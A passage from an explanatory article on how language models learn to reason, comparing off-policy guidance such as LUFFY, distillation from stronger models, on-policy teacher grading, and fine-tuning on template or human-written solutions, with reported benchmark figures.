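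*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) describes LUFFY, which adds outside solutions to the model's own attempts. If all 15 of the model's attempts fail, one correct outside solution becomes the group's only success, and the GRPO formula gives it an advantage of +3.87. The model then trains on the solution's tokens as if it had written them. During training, the model's answers first grew towards the length of the outside solutions, and later its own attempts contributed more. Its token probabilities also stayed more spread out than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues tried LUFFY with their human-written solutions and could not get it to train stably.

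### Demonstrations from a stronger model

In distillation, a stronger model writes the demonstrations. Yue and colleagues compared a 7B model before and after distillation from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was higher than the base model's at every number of attempts (k), whereas the models trained with rewards lost their lead as k grew. Wu and colleagues likewise found that, in one comparison, supervised fine-tuning kept or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four.

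Distillation can have this effect because the training examples come from the teacher. Suppose a teacher uses two methods equally often, and the student uses one of them in only 0.1% of its attempts. Half of the teacher's responses demonstrate the method that is rare for the student. If the student learns from its own attempts instead, it uses that method once in 1,000 tries, and a reward can reinforce the method only after one of those tries succeeds.

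The models in these comparisons also had different amounts of training material. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, often thousands of tokens long, while the reward-trained models in Yue and colleagues' main experiments were trained on two modest sets of problems. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from the number and range of problems rather than the kind of signal.

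A stronger model can also grade the student's own attempts. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the student writes an answer, and the teacher computes its own probability for each token. A token gets a penalty if the teacher's probability is lower than the student's. On an example question about ice cubes in a frying pan, the student treated the problem as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that led to this mistake but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from those phrases.

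This grading makes efficient use of data. After fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 60% on AIME 2024. Training on about 77,000 more prompts with teacher grading raised its score to 70%, a gain equivalent to three problems on the test. By extrapolating a trend, Thinking Machines estimates that ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts in total to reach 70%.

Like a reward, however, grading can only reinforce methods that appear in the student's attempts, because the teacher assesses only what the student writes. Thinking Machines therefore first uses ordinary fine-tuning to make new tokens likely enough to appear, then applies grading.

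### The source and variety of the examples

In Zhai and colleagues' search experiment, fine-tuning lost more two-step questions than it gained. This doesn't conflict with the results on distillation, because the examples came from a fixed template rather than a stronger model. A teacher that uses some search strategy 10% of the time would demonstrate it in about 20 of 200 examples, while a template with a single, different strategy would never demonstrate it, however many questions the template covers.

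Fine-tuning raises the probability of what the examples contain and lowers the probability of everything else. When the examples show only one sequence of searches per question, the model loses its other ways of finding the answer. This fits both the drop in different search sequences and the better first-attempt accuracy on comparison questions, which the template usually suits. The explanation is likely but unproven, because nobody has repeated the experiment with varied examples from a stronger model.

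*POPE* suggests that human authorship matters too. The complete human solutions were correct and carried far more information than a verdict, but training on them lowered every score except those on the hard problems themselves. Qu and colleagues blame the difference in style, since people write finished solutions, while the model had learned to reason at length, try things and go back. Fine-tuning did less damage when the model wrote the endings itself. The human text helped when it served only as a hint, so for a model that already reasons at length, it was more useful in the context than as a text to imitate.

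The human and model solutions also differed in length and detail, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them. A fair test would need people to write down their false starts as well as their results, which is expensive, or a model to expand human solutions without changing their ideas. The distillation results don't provide a fair test either, since they all used text from models.

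Training data from a more capable source may be worse for some purposes. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which contain facts that no pretrained model could know. Such training tends to weaken a model's general ability to follow instructions, so Thinking Machines mixed in ordinary chat responses. Qwen3-8B's own responses preserved its chat ability better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B. Hübotter and colleagues found a related pattern in programming. Qwen3-8B reached 42.7% when they fine-tuned it on correct answers it had written after reading feedback, compared with 48.8% when they used the feedback to correct its own first attempts.

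Unlike the chat responses, the company documents were used to supply facts, so their style mattered less than their having been written by people outside the model. A stronger model can supply only what it knows or can work out, and models trained repeatedly on model-written text gradually lose rare material that fresh human text restores.
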